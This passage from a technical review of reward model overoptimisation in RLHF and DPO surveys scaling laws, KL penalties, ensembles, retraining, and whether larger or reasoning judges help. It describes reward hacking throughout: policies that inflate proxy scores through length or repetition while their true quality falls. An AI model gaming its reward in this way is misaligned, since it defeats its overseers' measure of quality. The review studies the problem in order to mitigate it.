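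Gao's team ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but no higher gold reward. The penalty only made the policy converge sooner, so its effect on the gold reward was like stopping the run early. They cautioned that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

On this account, the penalty helps a policy that would otherwise go past its peak and holds back one that hasn't reached it. Two 2026 experiments fit that pattern. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues found that the gold reward of a 1-billion-parameter policy collapsed when the penalty was very weak. Ordinary training with a stronger penalty peaked at a divergence of about 100. In the creative-writing experiments in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*,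 weakening the penalty from β = 0.1 to 0.002 instead raised the best gold rating from 357 to 1,122. Those policies seem to have stayed close to their starting point, with a recorded divergence below 1, although smoothing makes the recorded values imprecise.

### How far the experiment generalises

The gold model and the proxies all came from the GPT-3 family, so they may all miss flaws that people would notice. If they do, the experiment makes the proxies look safer than they would be with human labels. The setup also leaves out errors that annotators share, which a larger reward model would only learn to predict better.

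Other teams have since reproduced the main pattern with newer models. Aouad and colleagues did so without training a policy, as described earlier. Ono's team did train a policy, using Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, and the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward collapsed. As their 1-billion-parameter policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards 50%, the accuracy of random guessing.

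### Overoptimisation in DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO is prone to overoptimisation even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, that differ in their loss function. They tried seven strengths of the KL penalty for each and used GPT-4 to compare the results with the summaries in the dataset.

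Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a weak penalty, the models often did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, has the same shape as the best-of-n law and fitted about as well as Gao's formula, so the results aren't evidence for the formula's logarithm in particular.

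The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and began to overoptimise almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less, and with IPO it showed little or no overoptimisation. The smallest model also relied much more on summary length. In DPO the policy and the implicit reward model are the same network, so we can't tell from this experiment which of the two benefits from the extra parameters. Gao's results suggest that it is mainly the reward model.

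The cause in DPO is that the loss constrains only the responses in the comparison data. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, A, B and C. One annotator prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared C with anything. The loss is lowest when training leaves the ratio between the probabilities of A and B unchanged. If A and B started out equally likely, the loss is the same for a policy that gives each of them 50% as for one that gives each almost nothing and puts nearly all its probability on C. The data contain no information about whether C is any good. In a small simulation, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the training data.

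### Retraining on fresh comparisons

The obvious repair is to retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons before the policy passes its peak. Gao and colleagues worked out what their law implies for this. Split a total distance d into k equal rounds, and assume that a and b stay the same in each round and that the distances add up. Each round contributes (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), and the k rounds together give:

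R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

Retraining over k rounds therefore adds b·d·log k. With the invented values a = 0.5 and b = 0.25, a single run to d = 8 would end below where it started, at −0.16, while four rounds of d = 2 would reach 2.6. Going from four rounds to eight would add 1.4, as much as going from one to two, but would need four more batches of labels instead of one. The formula must also fail when the rounds become very short.

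The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model slows overoptimisation, but with smaller gains each round. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), the most robust approach was to train each new reward model on all the comparisons so far and restart the policy from its original checkpoint. Reward models with 160 million parameters consistently beat ones with 70 million, so size still helped even with retraining.

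### Ensembles and other repairs

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained separately on the same task. The policy's reward is the lowest of their scores, or their average minus a penalty for disagreement, so a response that exploits one model's mistake no longer earns a high reward. Ono and colleagues cite work by Thomas Coste's team in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation in Gao's setup, and work by Jacob Eisenstein's team in which ensembles failed because every member had learned the same misleading feature.

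Ono's team also tested whether three small reward models could replace a larger one with about as many parameters as the three combined. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's response to a human-written one, on summaries and on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. SignCert-PO is the team's own fix.

| Training | Pythia 1B, summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B, AlpacaFarm | Qwen2.5 3B, AlpacaFarm |
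|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 15.7% | 27.3% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| One reward model | 21.0% | 66.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Three smaller reward models | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

On AlpacaFarm, ordinary training left both policies worse than before, while training with the ensemble left them about as good as they started. On summaries, the ensemble did worse than a single reward model, and for Pythia, using larger reward models in the ensemble didn't help. Several small reward models are evidently not a dependable substitute for one larger one.

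SignCert-PO keeps a single reward model and gives less weight to responses whose GRPO advantages appear sensitive to errors in that model. If the weights in the reward model's final scoring layer are wrong by up to ε, a response's advantage could be wrong by up to ε times the distance between the reward model's internal state for that response and the group's average. The method subtracts this amount from the size of the advantage. With ε = 0.1 and a distance of 4, an advantage of 1 shrinks to 0.6, while an advantage of 0.2 becomes −0.2, which reverses the update for that response.

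This adds almost no computing time, and it helped most when the proxy was small or trained on few comparisons. It made little difference when the proxy was already reliable. On summaries with Qwen2.5 1.5B, another method, which changes how the reward model is trained, did better at 78.3%. Ono's team tuned every method against the gold model. A developer wouldn't have one and would need new human comparisons to choose the settings.

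*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method meant to keep the reward model up to date as the policy changes. R2M gives the reward model the policy's internal state for each response. After every step, it retrains only the small part that combines this state with the reward model's own representation of the response. R2M raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a public test of chat responses, by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points compared with the same training without it. It needs no new labels, because it trains on pairs of responses that the reward model itself scored highest and lowest. If the reward model scores a bad response highest, this training will strengthen the mistake.

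## Does it help to make the reward model larger than the policy?

Making the reward model larger than the policy usually helps, but the gains are modest, and on some tasks there are none. In Gao's earlier experiment, the proxy reward models kept improving with size up to 3 billion parameters, well beyond the policy's 1.2 billion.

Three later studies examined this question with newer models. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) compares two reward models for a policy from Zhipu AI. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* compares reward models up to ten times the size of the policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov) tests judges and policies of many sizes on creative writing.

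| Study | Policy parameters | Reward model parameters | Training method | What the team measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 9 billion, with some runs up to 200 billion | 9 and 32 billion, with some runs at 200 billion | PPO and GRPO | Reasoning, knowledge and chat |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | 7 billion | 7 to 72 billion | GRPO | Chat, mathematics and code |
| *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* | 0.6 to 8 billion | 0.6 to 14 billion | Online DPO | Stories, rated by a 32-billion-parameter judge |

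### Reasoning tasks

Hou's team trained its 9- and 32-billion-parameter reward models on the same data. The models learned from preference pairs for chat and learned to mark solutions right or wrong for mathematics and code. The team then used each reward model to train GLM4-9B. Before RLHF, GLM4-9B averaged 50.7% across five tests: MATH and GSM8K (mathematics), LiveCodeBench (programming), GPQA (science) and MMLU (general knowledge).

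| Method and responses per prompt | Average with 9-billion reward model | Average with 32-billion reward model |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, 4 responses | 52.3% | 53.5% |
| PPO, 16 responses | 53.0% | 53.6% |
| GRPO, 4 responses | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| GRPO, 16 responses | 53.1% | 53.9% |

With PPO and four responses, the smaller reward model added 1.6 points and the larger one 2.8. The larger one's advantage was greatest on GPQA (2.5 points) and MATH (2.1). The two were almost equal on LiveCodeBench, and MMLU was 0.6 points lower with the larger one. Differences this small on single tests could be partly due to chance, but the larger reward model had the higher average in all four comparisons.

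Sampling more responses also helped, and it roughly halved the advantage of the larger reward model. But under GRPO, going from 4 to 16 responses with the small reward model added only 1.1 points and quadrupled the computation. Switching to the large reward model at four responses added 1.6 points and, by the operation counts given earlier, would raise the computation by only about 43%.

The gains from training were much smaller than those from best-of-n with the same reward models. The larger reward model could evidently pick out better responses than the policy learned to write. Hou and colleagues also found that test scores rose quickly early in training and then levelled off while the reward kept climbing.

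Other experiments suggest that enlarging the reward model helps both when it is smaller than the policy and when it is larger. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) describes reward models that score the intermediate steps of a solution. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, replacing a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model with a 7-billion-parameter one raised the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter policy from 73.8% to 77.6% and that of another from 90.4% to 93.8%.

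*Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026) extends the comparison to reward models larger than the policy. Its 7-billion-parameter policy answers questions about images and learns when to call tools. On V*, a test of finding small details in images, the policy's accuracy was 69.1% before training. It reached 80.1% with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, 85.9% with 14 billion, 88.0% with 32 billion and 90.1% with 72 billion. More than half of the improvement between the smallest and largest reward models came from the increase from 7 to 14 billion parameters.

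### Chat and response length

Hou and colleagues found that the smaller reward model was clearly better on general chat. They measured this on AlignBench, a Chinese test, after removing its reasoning questions. They attribute the result to the larger model fitting noise in the preference labels. This would also explain why size helped on reasoning, where the training labels came from known answers.

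NVIDIA's team found the opposite. It trained a 7-billion-parameter policy, AceReason-Nemotron, against reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the largest gave the best result on ArenaHard, a test of difficult chat prompts. Cleaner labels may partly explain this, since the team had removed pairs that annotators in one of its main datasets rated as about equal. But the two studies used different policies, languages and tests, so the cause of the disagreement is uncertain.

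Response length accounted for much of the difference between the reward models in *Nemotron-Cascade*. The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward by writing longer responses. Its ArenaHard score was considerably lower under style control, a statistical correction for features such as length and formatting. Response length stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter model.

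Training against the small reward model also tended to collapse. The team tried to prevent this by averaging the loss over whole responses instead of individual tokens and by compressing extreme rewards into a fixed range. All three runs in the table used a weak KL penalty, and each score comes from the best checkpoint before the collapse.

| Training against the 7-billion-parameter reward model | Best step | ArenaHard | ArenaHard with style control |
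|---|---|---|---|
| Loss averaged over tokens | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| Loss averaged over responses | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| The same, with squeezed rewards | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

The last change added 400 steps of stable training and 2.1 points on ArenaHard, but the style-controlled score fell by 0.8. The extra training seems to have improved the responses' style more than their content. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without any of these measures, including the KL penalty. But NVIDIA's team checked this on a different, stronger policy, so reward-model size may not be the only reason.

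The largest reward model also led to a score about 3 percentage points higher than the smallest did on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The competition has 30 problems, so the difference is about one correct answer. The RLHF prompts contained no mathematics, so the gain can't come from better judgements of solutions. The team found that RLHF in general makes responses less verbose and repetitive, which may help a policy finish its reasoning within the length limit.

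The evidence on code is less clear. The text of *Nemotron-Cascade* reports differences of at most 1% between reward models, but a figure caption reports a noticeable loss of coding ability with the smaller ones.

### Judges of creative writing

Raychev's team used a learned judge as its gold model. They took pairs of human-written Reddit stories on the same prompt and treated the story with more votes as the better one. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs, and its choices matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used this gold judge to relabel about 21,800 more pairs and trained smaller judges on them.

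During policy training, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt, and a small judge compared them in both orders. Online DPO trained the policy on the pair unless the two verdicts cancelled out. Every ten steps, the team saved the policy's stories, and the gold judge later compared them to produce Elo ratings. A lead of 400 Elo points means winning ten times as often as losing, and a lead of 100 means winning about 64% of the time.

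A policy with 4 billion parameters continued to benefit from larger judges even when the judge was larger than the policy. Its average score over the five best snapshots of each run was 1,467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,513 with 8 billion and 1,630 with 14 billion. At that last score, the policy would win about 72% of comparisons with the one trained using the 4-billion-parameter judge.

These were answer-only judges, which output only the verdict. The team also trained judges that write out their reasoning first. These improved less regularly with size, and the policy trained with the 8-billion-parameter judge scored slightly higher than the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge (1,488 against 1,437).

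At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on the fixed set of human-written stories. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the policy reached a higher peak with an answer-only judge:

| Policy parameters | Judge parameters | Elo lead of answer-only over reasoning, at the peak | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
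| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Only five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero, and the intervals cover only uncertainty in the recorded comparisons. The team trained one policy per setting, so it is unknown how much a repeat run would change the result. The ratings also fluctuate. In a separate comparison, one policy's rating rose by 128 points in ten steps, about as much as the average lead in the table (126 points). Taking the peak of each run favours snapshots that rated highly by chance, although averaging the five best snapshots gave the same seven-to-one split.

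The policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points by the end of the run compared with 60 for the others. In one run, the gold rating fell from 803 to 501 while the training judge's rating of the policy kept rising.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the answer-only judges learned by imitating the gold judge's verdicts, while the reasoning judges learned through GRPO. A judge could also become less useful for training a policy as its accuracy rose. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 79.2% accuracy after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained the better policy.

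The gold judge may also favour answer-only judges because it is an answer-only model from the same Qwen3 family. To check this, Raychev's team had a much larger Qwen3 model compare stories from the best snapshots in two of the settings. It chose the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons, a result the team rightly calls inconclusive.

The check supports the original ranking even less when its results are compared with the Elo leads. Leads of 135 and 269 points imply that the answer-only policy should win about 68% and 82% of comparisons, but it won 17 of 40 (43%) in the first setting and 25 of 40 (63%) in the second. The upper ends of the 95% intervals for these rates are only 58% and 76%. The Elo leads are uncertain too, but the difference between the policies was evidently much smaller under the second judge than under the gold judge.

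Many of the stories had also become similar. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and an answer-only judge of the same size, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. A reader who saw several of them would probably mind the repetition, but a judge that is given only two stories at a time can't detect it.

The evidence for the 14-billion-parameter judge's advantage comes only from the gold judge, because the second judge didn't compare policies trained with judges of different sizes. A larger Qwen3 model may be better at imitating the gold judge, which is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, including preferences that people don't share. The study also covers only creative writing.

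### Why accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't settle the choice

A fixed test set contains responses collected before policy training, often from other models, but during policy training the reward model has to rank the current policy's responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* shows how far the two can differ. The team trained reward models for a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. An existing reward model supplied the gold reward.

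| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| Gold ranking with compressed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

The third model's accuracy on UltraFeedback is 13 points higher than the first's, so a developer who relied on that measure would choose the third, even though it is 7 points worse at ranking the policy's outputs. The team found that reward models like the third were poor at training policies and tended to cause overoptimisation.

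The last column measures how widely the reward model's scores vary among the responses the policy is likely to write. Suppose a policy writes two responses equally often. One reward model scores them 0.5 and −0.5, and another scores them 0.05 and −0.05. Both rank the pair correctly, so they are equally accurate, but the second pushes the policy towards the better response only a tenth as strongly.

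The team proved in general that the time training needs to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the average reward variance. In the example, the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.0025, which raises this lower limit on training time by a factor of 4.6.

Multiplying every score by ten would fix the problem in the example, so the team put all its reward models on the same overall scale. Even on that scale, a reward model can have low variance if it mostly separates terrible responses from decent ones and the policy writes only decent ones. Variance therefore depends on both the reward model and the policy, which helps explain why different policies did best with different reward models.

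To separate the effect of variance from that of accuracy, the team built the last reward model in the table by squeezing the gold reward's scores together without changing their order. Over six passes through the prompts, training on this model raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first few passes, training on one of the less accurate models worked better than training on the gold reward. That advantage wouldn't last, because gains from a faulty reward model level off sooner, and training on it can eventually make the policy worse.

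Reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in gold reward after one pass, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, including the one built to fail, so they are weak evidence of how strong the relationship is among ordinary reward models.

Best-of-n doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the order of the scores. A perfectly accurate reward model is therefore always the best choice, however close together its scores are. This may be one reason the reward models in *Does RLHF Scale?* helped best-of-n more than training.

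Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, argue that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They trained small T5 models to answer factual questions, using reward models saved at different points in their own training. For relevance, factual accuracy and completeness, the best policy came from a reward model of intermediate accuracy.

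This is weak evidence, because the judges that graded the policies were only 70% to 78% accurate. For relevance, the grading judge was 69.6% accurate, while the best reward model tested reached about 69%. A policy could therefore score well by matching the judge's mistakes. Chen and colleagues also didn't vary the reward model's size.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that a more accurate reward model helps up to a point. It used PPO to train an 8-billion-parameter policy against many reward models. Reward models with low scores on the benchmark produced worse policies, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced policies that were about equally good.

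Reward models often failed to improve a policy built on a different base model, even when they had top scores. This could matter to anyone who wants a larger reward model, because the largest one available may come from a different model family than the policy. But the mismatch isn't always harmful. NVIDIA's final policies started from Qwen3, while their 72-billion-parameter reward model started from Qwen2.5.

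Size is an even worse guide than accuracy when reward models come from different developers. Among four public reward models used in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 90.9 on the original RewardBench, while an 8-billion-parameter model scored 74.5.

A developer choosing between a small and a large reward model can test both on new comparisons of the current policy's responses. Five hundred comparisons would cost $500 to $5,000 at Lambert's prices and would give each model's accuracy with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The developer could also use the same responses to measure the variance of each model's scores.

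### Pre-training as an alternative to size

A small reward model can also improve through more training. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, introduced a method called POLAR that needs no human labels for most of its training. They collected responses from a large pool of language models. The reward model reads a prompt and two responses, and learns to give a higher score when the same language model wrote both:

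loss = −log sigmoid(r(A₁, A₂) − r(A₁, B₁))

Here A₁ and A₂ are two responses from one language model, and B₁ is a response from another. The labels cost nothing, because the developer knows which model wrote each response. The reward model learns to detect differences between responses but doesn't learn which ones people prefer.

In a second stage, human annotators rank three responses to a prompt. The best response replaces A₁, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst. Later, during policy training, the reward model compares each of the policy's responses with a reference answer written by a person or a strong language model.

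The team trained POLAR models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters and used them to train four policies with PPO. The table gives average scores on 20 benchmarks. The comparison model is a version of WorldPM, the 72-billion-parameter model already trained on 15 million preference examples.

| Reward model | InternLM3, 8 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
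| None (starting policy) | 56.5 | 47.4 | 55.0 | 64.5 |
| WorldPM, 72 billion | 60.5 | 49.6 | 58.8 | 67.2 |
| POLAR, 1.8 billion | 62.6 | 52.7 | 60.4 | 68.6 |
| POLAR, 7 billion | 63.2 | 56.3 | 60.9 | 70.5 |

The 1.8-billion-parameter model beat WorldPM, which is 40 times its size, with every policy. But it had the advantage of a reference answer during policy training, which WorldPM wasn't given. To measure how much the reference helped, Dou and colleagues skipped the pre-training stage, trained reward models with and without references, and used them on the InternLM3 policy.

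| Reward model for InternLM3 | 1.8 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| With reference answers | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| With reference answers and pre-training | 62.6 | 63.2 |

With reference answers alone, the 7-billion-parameter model matched WorldPM. Pre-training then added more points than the references had, at both model sizes. It also reduced the benefit of a larger model. Going from 1.8 to 7 billion parameters added 2.1 points for ordinary reward models but only 0.6 with references and pre-training. With Llama 3.1 as the policy, however, the larger POLAR model was still 3.6 points better than the smaller one.

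The references weren't enough by themselves, since InternLM3's average stayed at 56.4 when it was trained to imitate them directly. But every training prompt needs a reference, so some of the money a developer saves by not using a large reward model goes to writing references or having a strong model generate them.

Pre-training also becomes more effective as the model grows, though slowly. In runs with 50 million to 1 billion parameters, the loss on held-out data fell in proportion to N^(−0.0425), where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger would have a loss about 9% lower. The two POLAR models predicted human preferences about equally well, yet the larger one trained better policies, so test accuracy again did not reflect a real difference.

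### What changes when the policy grows

Gao's team found that a policy five times larger gained less from the same reward model, but its performance peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Hou and colleagues also found that larger policies gained less, across a much wider range of policy sizes. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, RLHF raised a 9-billion-parameter policy's scores on mathematics, code and science by an average of 4.4 points, and a 200-billion-parameter policy's scores by 1.9 points.

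The reward model was more than three times the size of the policy in the first case and less than a sixth of its size in the second. Gains also shrank as the policy grew with a 200-billion-parameter reward model, so the small reward model may not be the only reason for the decline. Larger policies start with higher scores and have fewer mistakes left to correct, which probably explains part of it.

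Reward model quality may explain some of the rest. In the POLAR experiments, WorldPM added 3.9 points to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy and 2.7 to the 32-billion-parameter one. The smaller POLAR model added 5.4 and 4.1. The larger POLAR model, the best of the three, added 6.0 to both. This is only one pair of policies, but it suggests that gains don't have to shrink as the policy grows.

The creative-writing results only partly match Gao's, because larger policies peaked after fewer steps when the judge reasoned. The best split of parameters between policy and judge also depended on the type of judge. An 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter judge did better than the reverse when the judge was answer-only (1,645 against 1,513), but worse when it reasoned (1,402 against 1,488).

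The team fitted a curve to all 16 runs and estimated that doubling the policy's size added 176 Elo points, while doubling the size of an answer-only judge added 136. By that estimate, enlarging the policy helps slightly more than enlarging the judge, as Cobbe's team had found with verifiers. But a developer pays for a larger judge only during training, and for a larger policy every time someone uses it. The 4-billion-parameter policy trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge was rated only 15 points below the 8-billion-parameter policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge, and the smaller policy needs about half as much computation per token.

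## Can a judge that reasons before its verdict replace a larger one?

On some test sets, a judge that reasons before its verdict can match a larger one, but it often needs more computation to do so. A generative reward model writes its judgement as text, so the computation it needs depends on how much it writes as well as on its size.

### From prompt to verdict

The judge's prompt contains the user's request, one or more responses, and instructions for assessing them. The judge writes out its reasoning, then gives a verdict in a fixed format so that a program can extract it. A pairwise judge picks the better of two responses, while a pointwise judge scores each response.

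*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, which first writes criteria that suit the request. It then criticises the responses against those criteria and scores each response from 1 to 10. Without the criteria, its average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 69.9% to 67.5%.

If the judge samples its text at random, it can reach different verdicts on the same responses, so developers can run it several times and combine the results. They take the majority verdict from a pairwise judge and add up or average the scores from a pointwise judge. Suppose response A gets scores of 7, 8 and 6 in three runs, and response B gets 7, 6 and 7. The first run is a tie, but A wins 21 to 20 overall. Rerunning an ordinary reward model doesn't help, because it gives the same score every time.

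### Training a judge on its verdicts

Developers can train a reasoning judge with reinforcement learning without grading its reasoning. The judge writes several judgements of the same responses, a program compares each verdict with a known label, and GRPO makes the judgements that reached the right verdict more likely. DeepSeek-GRM first learned to imitate sampled judgements that agreed with the labels. During reinforcement learning, it then received a reward of 1 for scoring the best response highest and −1 otherwise.

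In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges with 8 and 70 billion parameters in this way, without any human comparisons. For 17,000 chat prompts, a language model wrote a distorted version of each prompt and answered that instead, and the team labeled this answer as the worse response. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse response was a solution with a wrong final answer.

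Pairwise judges often change their verdict when the two responses swap places. The trained 8-billion-parameter judge did so on 36.8% of pairs in a test of correctness. Rewarding it only when it was right in both orders cut this to 28.7%, and it was then right in both orders on 43.9% of pairs. A pointwise version, which scores each response separately, ranked 53.8% of pairs correctly and gave both responses the same score in 9.4%. Pointwise judging also removes the need to compare every pair.

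In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, reinforcement learning with GRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold judge from 60.0% to 83.2%, while training the judge to imitate a 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning raised it to only 64.7%. But rewarding only the verdict also reinforces bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

### The cost of writing a judgement

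Suppose a 7-billion-parameter policy writes a 500-token response, and a judge of the same size writes 2,000 tokens about it. The table uses the earlier estimate that reading a token takes as many operations as writing one. It also assumes that the judge reads the response once and reuses the result for all eight verdicts. It leaves out the prompt and the attention mechanism.

| Judge with 7 billion parameters | Tokens read and written | Computation relative to writing the response | Scalar reward model that needs the same computation |
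|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 500 | 1 time | 7 billion |
| Reasoning judge, one verdict | 2,500 | 5 times | 35 billion |
| Reasoning judge, eight verdicts | 16,500 | 33 times | 231 billion |

So the compute this judge uses for eight verdicts would be enough for a reward model 33 times its size to read the response once. The judge is also slower than a reward model, because it has to write as well as read. It can write the eight judgements in parallel, but each takes 2,000 sequential runs, four times as many as the policy needed to write the response.

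In GRPO without a reference copy, generating the response and updating the policy take 4,000 operations per parameter. The scalar reward model adds 1,000, one reasoned verdict adds 5,000, and eight add 33,000. Replacing the scalar model with eight verdicts makes the whole training step take 7.4 times as much compute.

The increase is much smaller if the policy reasons at length and the judge reads only its answer. If the policy writes 9,500 tokens of reasoning before the 500-token answer, one verdict adds about 6% to the policy's computation and eight verdicts add 41%.

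### Many verdicts from a small judge

Whitehouse's team tested J1 on PPE, a benchmark of about 23,000 pairs covering human preferences and correctness. DeepSeek's team averaged accuracy over both halves of PPE and two other benchmarks, so its figures aren't comparable with J1's.

| Judge | 1 verdict | 8 verdicts | 32 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1, 8 billion | 59.8% | – | 61.3% |
| J1, 70 billion | 69.6% | – | 70.4% |
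| DeepSeek-GRM, 27 billion | 67.9% | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek-GRM with filtered verdicts | – | 72.0% | 72.8% |

For J1, voting was a poor substitute for size. A majority vote of 32 judgements from the smaller model was 8.3 points less accurate than one judgement from the larger model, even though it took 3.7 times as much computation, assuming all judgements are equally long. If each verdict had an independent 59.8% chance of being right, a majority of 32 would be right about 87% of the time. Voting actually raised accuracy by only 1.5 points, so the judge must mostly repeat its mistakes, which voting can't correct.

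DeepSeek-GRM gained more, but most of the gain came from the first eight verdicts. The single-verdict figure also exaggerates the gain from voting, because it comes from random sampling. When the judge always chose its most likely next token, one verdict scored 69.9%, only 1.1 points below the score with 32 votes. The filter in the last row is a scalar reward model that discards the half of the judgements it rates least reliable.

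On RewardBench, 32 votes from the 27-billion-parameter judge did about as well as one verdict from a 671-billion-parameter judge trained by the same team. This is the best evidence in the two papers that repeated reasoning can replace size. But the larger judge, built on DeepSeek-V3, uses only about 37 billion parameters for each token, so with judgements of equal length, the smaller judge's 32 votes take about 23 times as much computation. The smaller judge does need less memory, since its parameters take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each, compared with 1,342 for the larger one.

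The team also trained a scalar reward model from the same 27-billion-parameter base, using all the compatible training data. It averaged 68.6%, 2.4 points below the reasoning judge with 32 votes. The scalar model scored higher on both halves of PPE, so the judge's advantage came entirely from the other two benchmarks.

### More solutions or more checking

With a fixed budget, a developer can also write more solutions instead of checking each one more carefully. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared these options on problems with a definite final answer. One method wrote many solutions and took the most common answer. The other had a reasoning judge check each solution several times and chose the one with the highest average score. With one model doing both jobs, the cost, measured in solutions, is:

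cost = S · (1 + λV)

Here S is the number of solutions, V is the number of checks on each, and λ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. The team's trained judges had λ = 2, so generating 32 solutions and checking each one 32 times takes as much compute as generating 2,080 solutions without checking them.

When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model checked answers to MATH problems, it needed 8 times as much computation to match majority voting. It needed 128 times as much to beat the best majority-vote result by 3.8%, or at most about five more correct answers on the 128 test problems. Checking helped more on hard problems. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, it nearly doubled the success rate but used 256 times as much computation.

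Singhi and colleagues found that, once the compute budget C is large enough to make checking worthwhile, the best number of solutions grows in proportion to C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution in proportion to C^0.39. Ten times the budget therefore justifies about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks on each, though more checks can't help if none of the solutions is correct.

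Scalar reward models change the comparison because they need so little computation to check a solution. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) had a 32-billion-parameter model write 32 solutions to each AIME 2025 problem. Checking them with a 1.5-billion-parameter scalar model added 2% to the computation, while checking each once with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge added about 155%.

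Choosing the solution with the highest scalar score gave 60.8% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for majority voting. Combining the two gave 69.1%. The combined method averages the scores of solutions that share an answer and subtracts a penalty if few solutions reached that answer, so one overrated solution can't easily win. It beat the reasoning judge at every budget below 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly the compute needed to write 35 solutions. Above that, a reasoning judge that checked each solution twice did better.

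Majority voting requires a program that can check whether two answers match. Two good essays on the same topic have no final answer in common, so these experiments don't show how to divide a budget for writing or advice.

### Reasoning judges in policy training

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested judges both on fixed responses and as the source of reward for policies. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They trained Qwen3 judges of several sizes to predict its scores from 0 to 9, then used these judges to train policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters. To get a finer reward from a single judgement, they averaged the ten possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it.

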